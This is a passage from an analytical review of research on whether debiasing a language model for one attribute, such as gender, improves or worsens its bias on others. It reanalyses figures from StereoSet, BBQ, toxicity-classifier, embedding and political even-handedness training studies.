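Chand and colleagues suggest that logit steering is often too weak to overcome a model's existing bias. The way they found the directions may have contributed to this weakness. They computed each direction from the model's final layer but subtracted it in the layer before, where the attribute may correspond to a somewhat different direction. For race, they give the example of contrasting "Black person" with "White person", although StereoSet's race questions also cover other groups, such as Hispanic people.

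### What the combined score hides

A more serious objection is that ICAT also falls when a model becomes worse at language. If an intervention lowers the language modelling score from 90 to 85 and leaves the stereotype score at 60, ICAT drops from 72 to 68. The model is as biased as before, but the evaluation records harm on that attribute. A rise in the stereotype score from 60 to about 62.2, with language ability unchanged, would lower ICAT by the same amount.

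The language modelling score fell in seven of the ten models, and the smaller models tended to lose more. The averages for profession look more like general damage than like bias moving. Correcting for profession lowered ICAT on profession by 3.16 points, and correcting for race lowered it by 3.20. If bias had moved from race to profession, the race correction should have lowered the profession score more than a correction meant to raise it, but the two lowered it by almost the same amount. Chand and colleagues attribute the 3.16-point loss to damage to the models' core linguistic capabilities.

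In the abstract of the journal version, Chand, Baca and Ferrara describe the 31.5% as degradations to "model coherence and performance along debiasing objectives". That description fits the measure better than a claim about bias alone would.

The stereotype scores alone would show how much of the harm was bias, but there is little evidence on them. For untrained attributes, Chand and colleagues show these scores in a scatter plot with one point per intervention and give no counts. They report a dense cluster of runs in which the stereotype score fell on the target attribute and rose on other attributes, and some runs in which it fell on both. But their description of the plot contradicts itself. As they define the axes, the corner where they place the cluster would hold runs in which the target got worse and the other attributes got better. They may have swapped the axes in the description.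 Either way, the plot supports the claim that bias moved to other attributes in some runs, but not an estimate of how often.

A falling stereotype score on an untrained attribute doesn't always mean less bias either. A model that can no longer follow the context will choose more or less at random between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations, which pushes its score towards the ideal value of 50. Something like this may have happened in one of the three largest improvements on untrained attributes, all of which came from BiasEdit. The language modelling score also rose in two of them, but it fell by more than 20% in the third.

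### Religion

When the researchers corrected for a different bias, religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, followed by gender. Chand and colleagues offer two explanations. Western texts often discuss religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and occupations, so changing how a model represents one of these may disturb its representation of religion. Alternatively, the scores for religion and gender may vary more because StereoSet has fewer questions about them (78 on religion, compared with 976 on race).

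The second explanation accounts for more of the pattern. It predicts large changes in both directions, with the second-largest changes in the attribute that has the second-fewest questions, which is gender. Entanglement could also produce changes in both directions, but there is no obvious reason why their size would then depend on the number of questions in the benchmark. The evidence that religion is especially vulnerable is therefore weak, though religion may well be entangled with race in these models.

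### Gender training and nine other attributes

Paraschou and colleagues avoid several of these problems. Their correction clearly worked, they tested it on far more questions, and they report results for each attribute separately. They trained the three models with one pass of DPO on BBQ questions about men and women. They removed 864 questions about transgender people from the gender category and treated transgender identity as a separate attribute, which left nine untrained attributes.

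After gender training, accuracy on held-out gender questions rose from 73.68% to 94.34% in Mistral, from 78.46% to 93.65% in Llama and from 94.07% to 98.44% in Qwen. Accuracy also rose on every untrained attribute in every model. All 27 of those increases were statistically significant, and they ranged from 1.39 points for race in Qwen to 16.10 points for race in Mistral. These figures are totals for each attribute, so they could hide losses for particular groups.

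But the totals combine ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", with disambiguated ones. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model gained or lost on each kind.

| Attribute | Mistral, ambiguous | Mistral, disambiguated | Llama, ambiguous | Llama, disambiguated | Qwen, ambiguous | Qwen, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (held-out questions) | +10.77 | +29.57 | +19.80 | +10.60 | +0.62 | +8.11 |
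| Transgender identity | +4.44 | +23.43 | +3.93 | +18.98 | +0.7 | +3.24 |
| Age | +1.94 | +23.62 | +6.35 | +9.73 | +8.38 | +3.26 |
| Disability | +2.20 | +26.74 | −3.98 | +9.13 | +4.24 | +4.89 |
| Nationality | +4.19 | +20.01 | +3.25 | +4.36 | +3.12 | +2.39 |
| Physical appearance | −11.02 | +25.13 | −14.34 | +20.25 | −2.41 | +8.75 |
| Race | +6.55 | +25.48 | +11.55 | +3.49 | +1.48 | +1.31 |
| Religion | +0.93 | +23.46 | +2.42 | +17.16 | +2.83 | +7.34 |
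| Socioeconomic status | +0.87 | +26.37 | −0.82 | +8.24 | +1.19 | +6.56 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.15 | +33.18 | −5.63 | +12.55 | −0.2 | +7.41 |

Two of the Qwen entries, +0.7 for transgender identity and −0.2 for sexual orientation, are recalculated from the overall and disambiguated results. The published figures for those cells (+13.66 and −2.09) are inconsistent with the rest of the data and are probably misprints.

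On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell from 88.77% to 77.75% in Mistral, from 57.60% to 43.26% in Llama and from 88.07% to 85.66% in Qwen. Out of 788 questions, Llama answered 113 fewer correctly and Qwen 19 fewer. Llama also got worse on sexual orientation (from 73.38% to 67.75%) and disability (from 50.77% to 46.79%). All five declines are statistically significant. The other three declines in the table are small and not statistically significant.

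Paraschou and colleagues judged significance with McNemar's test, which ignores every question that a model got right both times or wrong both times. If $b$ answers changed from wrong to right and $c$ from right to wrong, the statistic for all but small numbers of changes is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

For disability in Llama, the net loss was 31 correct answers and the p-value was 0.011, which implies that about 150 of the 778 answers changed. Roughly 60 became correct and 90 became incorrect. So a model whose accuracy on an attribute barely moves may still be answering many individual questions differently.

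The researchers also report that accuracy on ambiguous questions improved by an average of 2.81 points in Mistral and 3.68 in Llama. These averages count gender twice, once for the training questions and once for the held-out ones. For the nine untrained attributes alone, the averages are 1.1 points in Mistral, 0.3 in Llama and, using the recalculated entries, 2.1 in Qwen. On disambiguated questions, which the text answers, the average gains on these attributes were 25.3 points in Mistral, 11.5 in Llama and 5.0 in Qwen. Nearly all of the overall improvement in Mistral and Llama therefore came from disambiguated questions.

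For physical appearance, Llama lost 14 points on one half of the questions and gained 20 on the other, and the total is the average of the two changes. Paraschou and colleagues compare the contrast between the totals and the separate results to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here the two halves moved in opposite directions, so there was no shared trend to reverse.

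### Is the decline on physical appearance a growth in bias?

For gender, the models learned both to name a person when the text identifies one and to answer "unknown" when it doesn't. Before training, Mistral answered fewer than half of the disambiguated questions about physical appearance correctly, and the researchers suspect that general safety training had made such models too cautious to name anyone. After training, it did much better on those questions but worse on the ambiguous ones about appearance. This is what one would expect if the readiness to name a person had spread to questions about appearance but the habit of answering "unknown" had not. A general loss of caution can't be the whole explanation, because all three models became more accurate on ambiguous questions about race and nationality.

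On ambiguous questions, BBQ's bias score multiplies the error rate by how strongly the wrong answers lean towards the stereotype, so more wrong answers do not necessarily mean more bias. In Llama, the error rate on physical appearance rose from 42.4% to 56.7%. This would have raised the bias score by about a third if the lean stayed the same, left it unchanged if the lean weakened by a quarter, and lowered it if the lean weakened by more. Paraschou and colleagues report only accuracy, so any of these is possible.

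Even so, physical appearance is the best evidence so far of harmful spillover in language models. The decline on this attribute occurred in three models from three companies, after a correction that achieved its aim. A user who asks one of the corrected models an unanswerable question is more likely to get a guess about someone based on their looks. It is unknown whether the guesses became more prejudiced, as "relocation" in the strict sense would require.

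### Invalid answers and the format of the test

Before the test questions, the researchers told the models to reply with a single letter. Untrained Mistral often failed to do so. The table shows how many valid answers each model gave before and after gender training.

| Attribute | Questions | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
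| Gender (held-out questions) | 961 | 880 | 954 | 961 | 961 | 961 | 961 |
| Transgender identity | 864 | 791 | 860 | 864 | 864 | 864 | 864 |
| Age | 3,680 | 3,295 | 3,643 | 3,668 | 3,680 | 3,680 | 3,680 |
| Disability | 1,556 | 1,475 | 1,548 | 1,556 | 1,556 | 1,556 | 1,556 |
| Nationality | 3,080 | 2,863 | 3,060 | 3,076 | 3,079 | 3,080 | 3,080 |
| Physical appearance | 1,576 | 1,471 | 1,575 | 1,568 | 1,576 | 1,576 | 1,576 |
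| Race | 6,880 | 6,332 | 6,815 | 6,875 | 6,877 | 6,880 | 6,880 |
| Religion | 1,200 | 1,120 | 1,199 | 1,198 | 1,199 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Socioeconomic status | 6,864 | 6,358 | 6,851 | 6,859 | 6,864 | 6,864 | 6,863 |
| Sexual orientation | 864 | 822 | 857 | 848 | 864 | 864 | 864 |

Across the nine untrained attributes, Mistral's share of valid answers rose from 92.3% to 99.4%. The other two models had almost no room to improve.

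The accuracy figures leave out invalid answers, so Mistral's results before and after training are based on different sets of questions. Counting invalid answers as wrong shrinks its decline on ambiguous questions about physical appearance from 11.0 points to 7.6. On sexual orientation, the same change turns a loss of 0.15 points into a gain of 0.9. The declines in Llama and Qwen are the same either way, because both models gave valid answers to all 788 ambiguous questions about appearance before and after training.

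Format could also account for some of the improvements. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested the models on similar questions from the same benchmark, which makes it hard to separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the format, or from a preference for options in certain positions. The test did differ from the training in some ways. It offered three answers, while each training pair contrasted two, and it required a letter, while the sample training pairs use phrases such as "The female teacher" as answers. The researchers take the models' success despite these differences as a sign of genuine learning. But a model could also succeed by learning to read a short passage, check whether it settles the question and answer briefly, which has little to do with gender. The study didn't include a comparison model trained on similar questions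 about, say, fruit, which would show how much of the change comes from that skill.

### Debiasing prompts have uneven effects

In the two studies so far, correcting one attribute produced uneven results across attributes. The same correction method can also work better for some attributes than for others when researchers apply it to each in turn. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found large differences of this kind. The researchers, who work at Apple, examined whether a language model's biases persist when a user gives it a task through a prompt, and whether debiasing prompts can prevent this.

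To test for gender bias, they gave the model sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was", and asked whom the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured the difference between how often the model picked it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. They then averaged the size of that difference over 40 occupations, so the ideal score is zero.

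The most successful existing method tested first presents the problem with neutral placeholders and then restores the original words. It cut gender bias from 27.79% to 5.67% in Llama 3 8B, from 9.88% to 5.98% in Llama 3 70B, and from 28.23% to 17.98% in Falcon 40B. Two methods that prompt the model to reconsider its answer slightly increased gender bias in Llama 3 8B.

The researchers also tried opening the prompt with a blunt reversal of the stereotype, along the lines of "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". This lowered the measure to 18.05% in Llama 3 8B but raised it to 28.96% in Llama 3 70B. In the larger model, biases under this prompt correlated at −0.80 with those measured without a task prompt, so occupations that had leaned male now tended to lean female. This overcorrection left the model with almost three times as much gender bias as an ordinary prompt did.

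For other attributes, Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on disambiguated questions from a smaller version of BBQ. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without debiasing and with three debiasing methods. In the reprompting method, they asked the model to revise its first answer. In the role method, they gave it an unbiased role to play and then asked it to reflect.

| Attribute | No debiasing | Neutral placeholders | Reprompting | Role and reflection |
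|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.72 | 82.44 | 78.81 | 81.55 |
| Nationality | 91.35 | 80.66 | 81.87 | 71.29 |
| Physical appearance | 76.51 | 59.39 | 55.63 | 57.60 |
| Religion | 80.56 | 74.71 | 65.68 | 55.56 |
| Socioeconomic status | 94.00 | 90.30 | 78.77 | 72.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.07 | 89.69 | 79.77 | 53.63 |

Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, but by very different amounts. Neutral placeholders, the method that worked so well for gender, lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on sexual orientation and 17.1 on physical appearance. Role and reflection, by contrast, lowered it most on sexual orientation, by 38.4 points, and least on age, by 6.2. Gender DPO instead raised accuracy on questions of this kind for every attribute.

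Sivakumar and colleagues also measured how closely the biases under each prompt matched those the model showed without a task prompt. A correlation near 1 means that the same groups fared badly in both settings, but it does not measure the size of the bias. A prompt could halve every bias and leave the correlation at 1. For age and socioeconomic status, the correlation stayed at 0.97 or above whatever the researchers tried. For physical appearance, reprompting lowered it from 0.81 to 0.64. For nationality, all three methods brought it below 0.4, where the results were inconclusive.

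Reprompting barely changed the correlation for sexual orientation, which was 0.75 at the method's own baseline and 0.73 afterward. The researchers report that reprompting made matters worse because they compare the 0.73 with the 0.47 from their standard prompt. That apparent deterioration probably comes from the different wording of the question.

None of these experiments corrected for one attribute and then tested another, so they aren't evidence of spillover. But they make the experiments that are evidence of it harder to interpret. The same method can lower a model's score by 2 points on one attribute and 17 on another, even when researchers apply it to each attribute separately. If correcting for gender harms answers about physical appearance more than answers about religion, the reason may be that answers about appearance are easier to disrupt, whatever the model has learned about gender.

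## The case that the improvement spreads to untrained attributes

In the study by Paraschou and colleagues, gender training raised total accuracy on all nine attributes it did not address. On the carryover view, we should expect such gains. A model that assumes the girl is bad at maths makes the same mistake as one that assumes the Jewish guest is greedy, because both infer something about a person from their group. If gender training teaches a model to stop making that kind of inference, the model should also do better on religion, race and age.

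### Generalized prejudice

This argument has a precedent in psychology. People who look down on ethnic minorities are also more likely to look down on women and gay people. Psychologists call this pattern generalized prejudice, a term that goes back to Gordon Allport's work in the 1950s. *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) cites a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities behind many measurements. In that analysis, a single general factor accounted for 50% to 60% of the variance in prejudice towards different groups.

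The finding is about differences between people, so it doesn't show that reducing one of a person's prejudices reduces the others. Tall people tend to have both long arms and long legs, but an operation that lengthens the legs doesn't lengthen the arms. A language model also differs from a person because it learns from text by millions of writers, some hostile to many groups and some to none. If the hostile writers express their various prejudices in similar ways, a model might learn one general habit of disparagement, and training it out of one bias could then weaken the whole habit. That is a reason to look for carryover in models, but only experiments can show whether it occurs.

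### Toxic comments

Cheng and colleagues tested whether reducing one bias also reduces others in toxicity classifiers, which sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic. Such a classifier may flag a harmless comment because it contains the word "black". The researchers trained a small neural network on 403,957 comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned, first without any correction and then with a constraint for gender, race or religion. The gender constraint, for example, required the classifier's error rates on comments about men and on comments about women to stay within a set distance of its rates on all comments. The limit was 2 percentage points for missed toxic comments and 3 points for false alarms.

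They measured bias on an attribute by adding up the remaining differences:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_i \big(|\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_i| + |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_i|\big)$$

FNR is the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses, FPR is the share of harmless comments that it flags, and $i$ indexes the groups in the attribute. Zero is ideal. The results are averages over five runs, in percentage points.

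| Corrected attribute | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 |
| Gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 |
| Race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 |
| Religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 |

Correcting for gender cut gender bias by 47%, race bias by 28% and religion bias by 36%. Correcting for religion reduced religion bias by almost the same amount. Correcting for race also reduced both of the other biases. But correcting for religion barely changed race bias and raised gender bias slightly, by 0.9 points. Cheng and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the rise may be noise, but there was clearly no improvement.

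Flagging fewer comments can't by itself explain why correcting for gender bias also reduced race bias. A classifier that flags fewer comments might seem less biased on every attribute, because it raises fewer false alarms about anyone, and all three corrections did reduce flagging. If 11.4% of the test comments were toxic, as in the dataset as a whole, the published scores imply that the original classifier flagged about 19% of comments and the corrected ones 11% to 12%. But the classifier corrected for religion flagged about as few comments as the other two, and its race bias didn't fall.

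The choice of measure matters more, because the measure compares each group with comments in general, not with the other groups in the same attribute. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments that mention black people, 30% of those that mention white people and 10% of harmless comments overall. It treats the two groups alike, yet its measured race bias is 40 points, 20 for each group. Much of the improvement from the gender correction may have been a reduction in this kind of bias. The classifier may have learned the useful general lesson that a comment isn't toxic merely because it mentions people's identity. These figures can't show whether it also came to treat comments about black and white people more equally.

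### Where the correlations turned negative

In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained word embeddings on about 56 million sentences from Reddit and then corrected them. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. To correct for an attribute, they removed the directions that represent it from the vectors of words that don't name its groups. Their score is the average distance between words for groups and words that should have no special link to them, such as "Muslim" and "terrorist", so a higher score means less bias.

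| Attribute measured | Original | Only another attribute corrected | Only this attribute corrected | Another corrected first, then this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.894 (gender), 0.890 (religion) | 0.925 | 0.892 (gender), 0.889 (religion) |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.865 |

Correcting one attribute hardly affected the others. The researchers expected this because the word lists for the three attributes don't overlap. The harm appeared when they corrected a second attribute after the first. Correcting for race raised the race score from 0.892 to 0.925 in the original embeddings, but in embeddings already corrected for gender, the score ended at 0.892, no better than at the start. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation between biases. The gender correction made the later race correction useless, but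 it didn't increase race bias itself, so this isn't relocation.

The researchers suggest that successive removals cancel out because the directions for different attributes partly oppose one another. Their results cast doubt on this. The final gender score was 0.654 whether they had first corrected for race or for religion, and the final religion score was 0.865 whether they had first corrected for gender or for race. If the loss depended on how two particular attributes relate, it should differ from pair to pair. A loss that is the same to three decimal places suggests a cause in the procedure, such as a problem with applying it to embeddings it has already altered.

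### Gender training with stereotyped sentences

Newer experiments test carryover in chat models. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on one kind of bias at a time and tested them on many. The training examples came from StereoSet's four attributes, excluding the unrelated continuations, and the test questions were the 15,678 ambiguous ones in BBQ. Six of BBQ's nine attributes, including age, disability and physical appearance, have no category of their own in StereoSet.

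The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the anti-stereotyped continuation, with DPO, which also uses the stereotyped continuation as the rejected answer. Their Bias-Free Score is the percentage of answers that do not follow the stereotype, so both "unknown" and an anti-stereotyped answer count as successes. A model that always picked the anti-stereotyped person would score 100 despite being extremely biased in the other direction.

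DPO on gender alone did about as well as DPO on all four kinds of bias, even though the gender set has only 993 examples and the mixed set has 8,497 (including repeats to balance the four kinds). The improvement from supervised fine-tuning spread less, and that method worked best when trained on all four kinds. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO generalizes better because it trains on examples of what to avoid as well as what to imitate. They chart the results for each attribute but give no table of scores.

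Most of the training runs improved Llama 3.1 8B, but almost all of them made Qwen 2.5 7B worse. The researchers suppose that Qwen was harder to correct because it started from a very low score, 44.28. That explanation doesn't fit well with their results for training on all four kinds of bias. A version of Llama trained to reason started almost as low, at 46.75, and DPO raised its score to 53.54. Qwen3 8B started higher, at 50.25, and fell to 45.90.

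Xu and colleagues also suggest that the gender examples may implicitly cover other biases. One of their sample pairs supports this. After a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the preferred continuation describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the rejected one an older white man with glasses. They call this a gender-profession stereotype, but the two continuations also differ in age, and the rejected one mentions race. A model trained on many such pairs would receive some direct training on attributes that the label "gender" leaves out, so some of the apparent carryover may be ordinary learning from the examples.

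### More answers of "unknown"

Like BBQ's own bias score, the Bias-Free Score can improve because the model answers "unknown" more often or because it follows the stereotype less often when it names someone. Xu and colleagues publish enough figures to separate these two effects for models trained on all four kinds of bias. The table shows both rates as rounded percentages, before training and after each method.

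| Model | "Unknown": before | DPO | Fine-tuning | Stereotyped share of named answers: before | DPO | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 37 | 13 | 63 | 66 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 78 | 70 | 63 | 65 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 | 10 | 11 | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18 | 29 | 1 | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 14 | 24 | 11 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | 17 | 2 | 66 | 65 | 61 |

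(The 70% for Mistral after fine-tuning is recalculated from its other scores. The published figure, 0.38%, is inconsistent with them.)

DPO improved four of the six models, and in all four the improvement came from more answers of "unknown". When these models did name someone, they followed the stereotype about as often as before, and slightly more often in Llama and Mistral. The training examples contained no "unknown" answers and the test prompts offered only the two people as options, so the models gave that answer without being offered it. The change that spread was therefore a greater tendency to decline the question, which is better for users when the question is ambiguous.

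Supervised fine-tuning had nearly the opposite effect on Llama. The stereotyped share of its named answers fell from 63% to 55%, the largest drop in the table, but it said "unknown" only half as often. The two changes cancelled out, so its Bias-Free Score stayed at about 52. DPO was the better method for Llama by that score, but fine-tuning was better at reducing stereotyped choices between two people. The figures don't break down gender-only training this way, so gender DPO may also have reduced the stereotyped share on some attributes.

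### Teaching a procedure

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, make the most deliberate attempt to teach a lesson that applies to every attribute. They adapted five techniques that psychologists teach people who want to overcome their prejudices:

- replacing a stereotype with a fairer interpretation
- imagining a person who contradicts it
- looking for facts about the individual
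- taking the perspective of the person concerned
- recalling a positive encounter with someone from the group

Each technique has three steps, and none depends on a particular group. To imagine a counterexample, for instance, the model identifies the stereotype, thinks of someone who defies it and adds details about that person. In one gender example, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees to management, and the model imagines Zephyr, a non-binary manager who has led teams on several continents. The same steps would work for a stereotype about Muslims or old people.

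The researchers fine-tuned models on a few hundred worked examples of these techniques, put a technique in the prompt, or asked the model to revise its first answer using one. To test whether the improvement carried over, they restricted the training examples to gender and measured Llama 3.1 8B's bias on other attributes. They measured bias as the distance from an unbiased score on standard benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ.

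All five techniques reduced average bias on the held-out attributes, though not necessarily on every one. Recalling a positive encounter carried over best, and replacing the stereotype carried over least.

Raj and colleagues report the largest reduction in bias on an untrained attribute as 14.8% in one place and 14.8 percentage points in another. The original Llama was about 15 points from neutral on CrowS-Pairs, so a 14.8% reduction would leave it about 13 points away, while a 14.8-point reduction would remove nearly all of the bias. The smaller effect is more likely, because the description of the gender experiment refers to percentage reductions.

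### How much of the improvement comes from training?

The training may contribute little even to that effect. The revision prompt is an instruction to remove any kind of bias from the answer, so if a model trained on gender examples then gives a better answer about religion, the improvement may come from the prompt. Raj and colleagues tested training and revision separately, using examples about all nine attributes. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B moved toward neutral on each test. WinoBias and WinoGender measure whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical occupations.

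| Test | Training only | Revision only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | +0.74 | +11.75 | +14.98 |
| StereoSet | +1.37 | +3.24 | +1.96 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −0.31 | +4.21 | +5.75 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | +1.76 | +1.44 | +3.22 |
| WinoBias | +1.52 | +15.66 | +18.69 |
| WinoGender | −3.33 | +3.33 | +5.00 |

Training alone changed little, and only its gains on StereoSet and on the disambiguated BBQ questions were statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding training to revision helped on five of the six tests in this model. In two larger models, revision usually worked better without training: on five of six tests in Llama 3.3 70B and on four of six in Qwen3.5 27B. If training on all nine attributes has such a small effect on its own, training on gender alone is unlikely to account for a large improvement elsewhere.

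The distances from neutral also hide some overcorrection. Revision took Llama 3.1 8B from 65.2 to 45.8 on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral. Training and revision together took it from 58.3 to 43.9 on StereoSet. Both scores ended closer to neutral but on the other side of it.

### A general instruction with uneven effects

Raj and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences about how others regard a person, such as "The woman was thought of as". A second model labelled each completion as negative, neutral, positive or other. Llama received one of the techniques in its prompt or used one to revise its answer, without any fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of negative completions for each group, based on 500 completions per cell.

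| Group | Original model | Technique in the prompt | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| White | 11.8 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| Women | 3.4 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Men | 6.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Gay | 34.2 | 2.6 | 16.2 |
| Straight | 36.0 | 17.6 | 18.4 |

With a technique in the prompt, the model wrote far fewer negative completions about black people and gay people. But the average gap between paired groups stayed at 9 points, because the individual gaps changed in different ways. The racial gap shrank from 22.4 to 8.0 points and reversed, so that white people now fared worse. The gap between gay and straight people grew from 1.8 to 15.0 points, because the prompt reduced negative completions about gay people much more than those about straight people.

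Revision worked better by this measure. It cut the racial gap to 4.8 points, with the direction again reversed, and left the gender and sexual orientation gaps almost unchanged, at 2.8 and 2.2 points. It did so partly by making the model more negative about both men and women. An instruction that in principle applies to every group can therefore have quite different effects on race, gender and sexual orientation.

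### What the successes have in common

The corrections that spread furthest taught the model something it could also apply to groups it hadn't been trained on. Paraschou and colleagues rewarded models for naming a person only if the text settled the question. In the toxicity experiment, the classifier could meet the gender constraint by giving less weight to any mention of identity. The techniques in *Debias It Yourself* are designed to be general. Correcting word embeddings, by contrast, removed directions specific to one attribute, so the model had nothing to apply elsewhere and biases involving other attributes didn't change.

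A general rule isn't enough by itself, though. Cheng and colleagues used the same constraint for religion as for gender, but only the gender correction spread. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, because the race correction also spread even though comments about black or white people were less common than comments about Christians, Jews or Muslims. Paraschou and colleagues found that gender training made models more accurate on ambiguous questions about race but less accurate on those about physical appearance.

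The benefit also depends on which rule the model learns. A model that learns to answer "unknown" when in doubt does better on ambiguous questions about any group, but this doesn't help a user who needs it to choose between two job applicants. A model that learns to ignore group membership would also treat the applicants more fairly. Either rule improves scores on tests made up only of ambiguous questions, such as the one in *BiasFreeBench*. Researchers also need disambiguated questions, where the model has to name someone, to tell the two rules apart.

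## Training political even-handedness and its effect on other attributes

Political even-handedness means holding every subject to the same standard, so it seems that a model could apply it to any group. Phan and colleagues trained a model to be even-handed about politics, then tested how it valued the lives of people of different races, religions and political views.

Two answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrate the bias the researchers wanted to remove. They gave the model identically worded requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. For Christianity, it produced ten headings, including abuse cover-ups, colonialism and hypocrisy. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered a critique of particular laws and movements, and added that Muslims are diverse. Either answer might be defensible by itself, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing them.

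### The training prompts

Phan and colleagues took their topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. They used a language model to select the roughly 500 that divide left and right in American or Western politics, then made two sets of 500 prompts from these topics.

One set contains requests for one-sided answers, for example about how good stricter gun laws are for public safety, or how bad they are for law-abiding citizens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores each response for helpfulness from 0 to 5. Refusals and "both sides" essays score 1. A response scores 5 if it argues the requested case with specific evidence and addresses strong counterarguments.

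The other set is neutral, with prompts such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each prompt, Gemini first wrote two reference answers, called anchors. It was told to appear objective in both while secretly slanting one to the left and the other to the right. As the sentiment judge, Gemini then rates the trained model's response from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor). It also rates the response's substance from 0 to 2, so that a model can't look balanced by saying nothing.

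### The reward

The model writes responses to a prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a response depends on the kind of prompt:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{help}}(h) & \text{for one-sided requests} \\ r_{\text{bias}}(b) \times r_{\text{sub}}(s) & \text{for neutral requests} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the helpfulness score, $b$ the position between the anchors and $s$ the substance rating. On one-sided requests, a refusal costs 2 points, a vague answer without evidence costs half a point, and the best answers earn 2. On neutral requests, the two factors multiply to give these rewards:

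| Slant of the response | No evaluation, or broken | Sits on the fence | Reaches a real conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Moderate, either way | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong, either way | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Because the factors are multiplied, a balanced response with no substance scores zero. A balanced response that reaches no conclusion scores lower than a moderately slanted one that does.

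Phan and colleagues argue that each half of the training would fail without the other. A model trained with only the sentiment reward could hedge, and one trained with only the helpfulness reward could argue whatever the user wanted. The substance rating discourages hedging on neutral prompts, but those prompts give the model no practice in arguing for a side because they never ask it to.

During training, each judge scores responses individually against a fixed standard, without comparing the left-wing and right-wing members of a pair. The two sides become more alike because both move towards that standard, so the method depends heavily on the standard of balance the judge applies.

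### Effects on political answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. They used GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini to score the results on their own paired topics, and they also ran Anthropic's even-handedness test, whose prompts differ substantially from theirs.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
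| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |

The trained model beat every other model tested on both consistency measures. The next best, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The improvement doesn't depend on using GPT-5.5 as the judge, since sentiment consistency also rose with three other judges, from 17–23% to 45–60%. A score of 61.5% still leaves a good deal of bias, since a model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50%.

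Sentiment consistency also captures differences in tone and framing that the even-handedness test largely misses. Before training, Qwen helped the two sides about equally in 82% of Anthropic's pairs, but its sentiment consistency was only 20.9%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 90% on Anthropic's test and about 40% on sentiment consistency.

Prompting for even-handedness did not achieve what the training did. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Part of that fall may come from the definition of helpfulness, because the instructions are to end one-sided essays with opposing views, and the judge lowers the score of responses that discuss those views at length.

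Training on material from both sides isn't enough either. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of progressive and conservative articles, and its score on Anthropic's test fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. Each article was slanted towards one side, whereas the sentiment reward in the Qwen experiment favoured balance within each response.

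The training also shifted Qwen's own policy preferences, although it did not target them. The researchers asked Qwen to choose between pairs of proposals for the US government and placed it on an axis running from Democratic to Republican politicians, whose preferences another language model had simulated. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, about a third of the way to zero. It remained left of centre on this axis, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney is at +9.5.

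### Exchange rates between lives

To find out whether the training affected other attributes, Phan and colleagues used a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Utility Engineering*. A model makes many forced choices between outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or a different number from another. From these choices the researchers estimate each outcome's utility, which is higher the more consistently the model prefers that outcome. For each group $X$, they then fit a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people:

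$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

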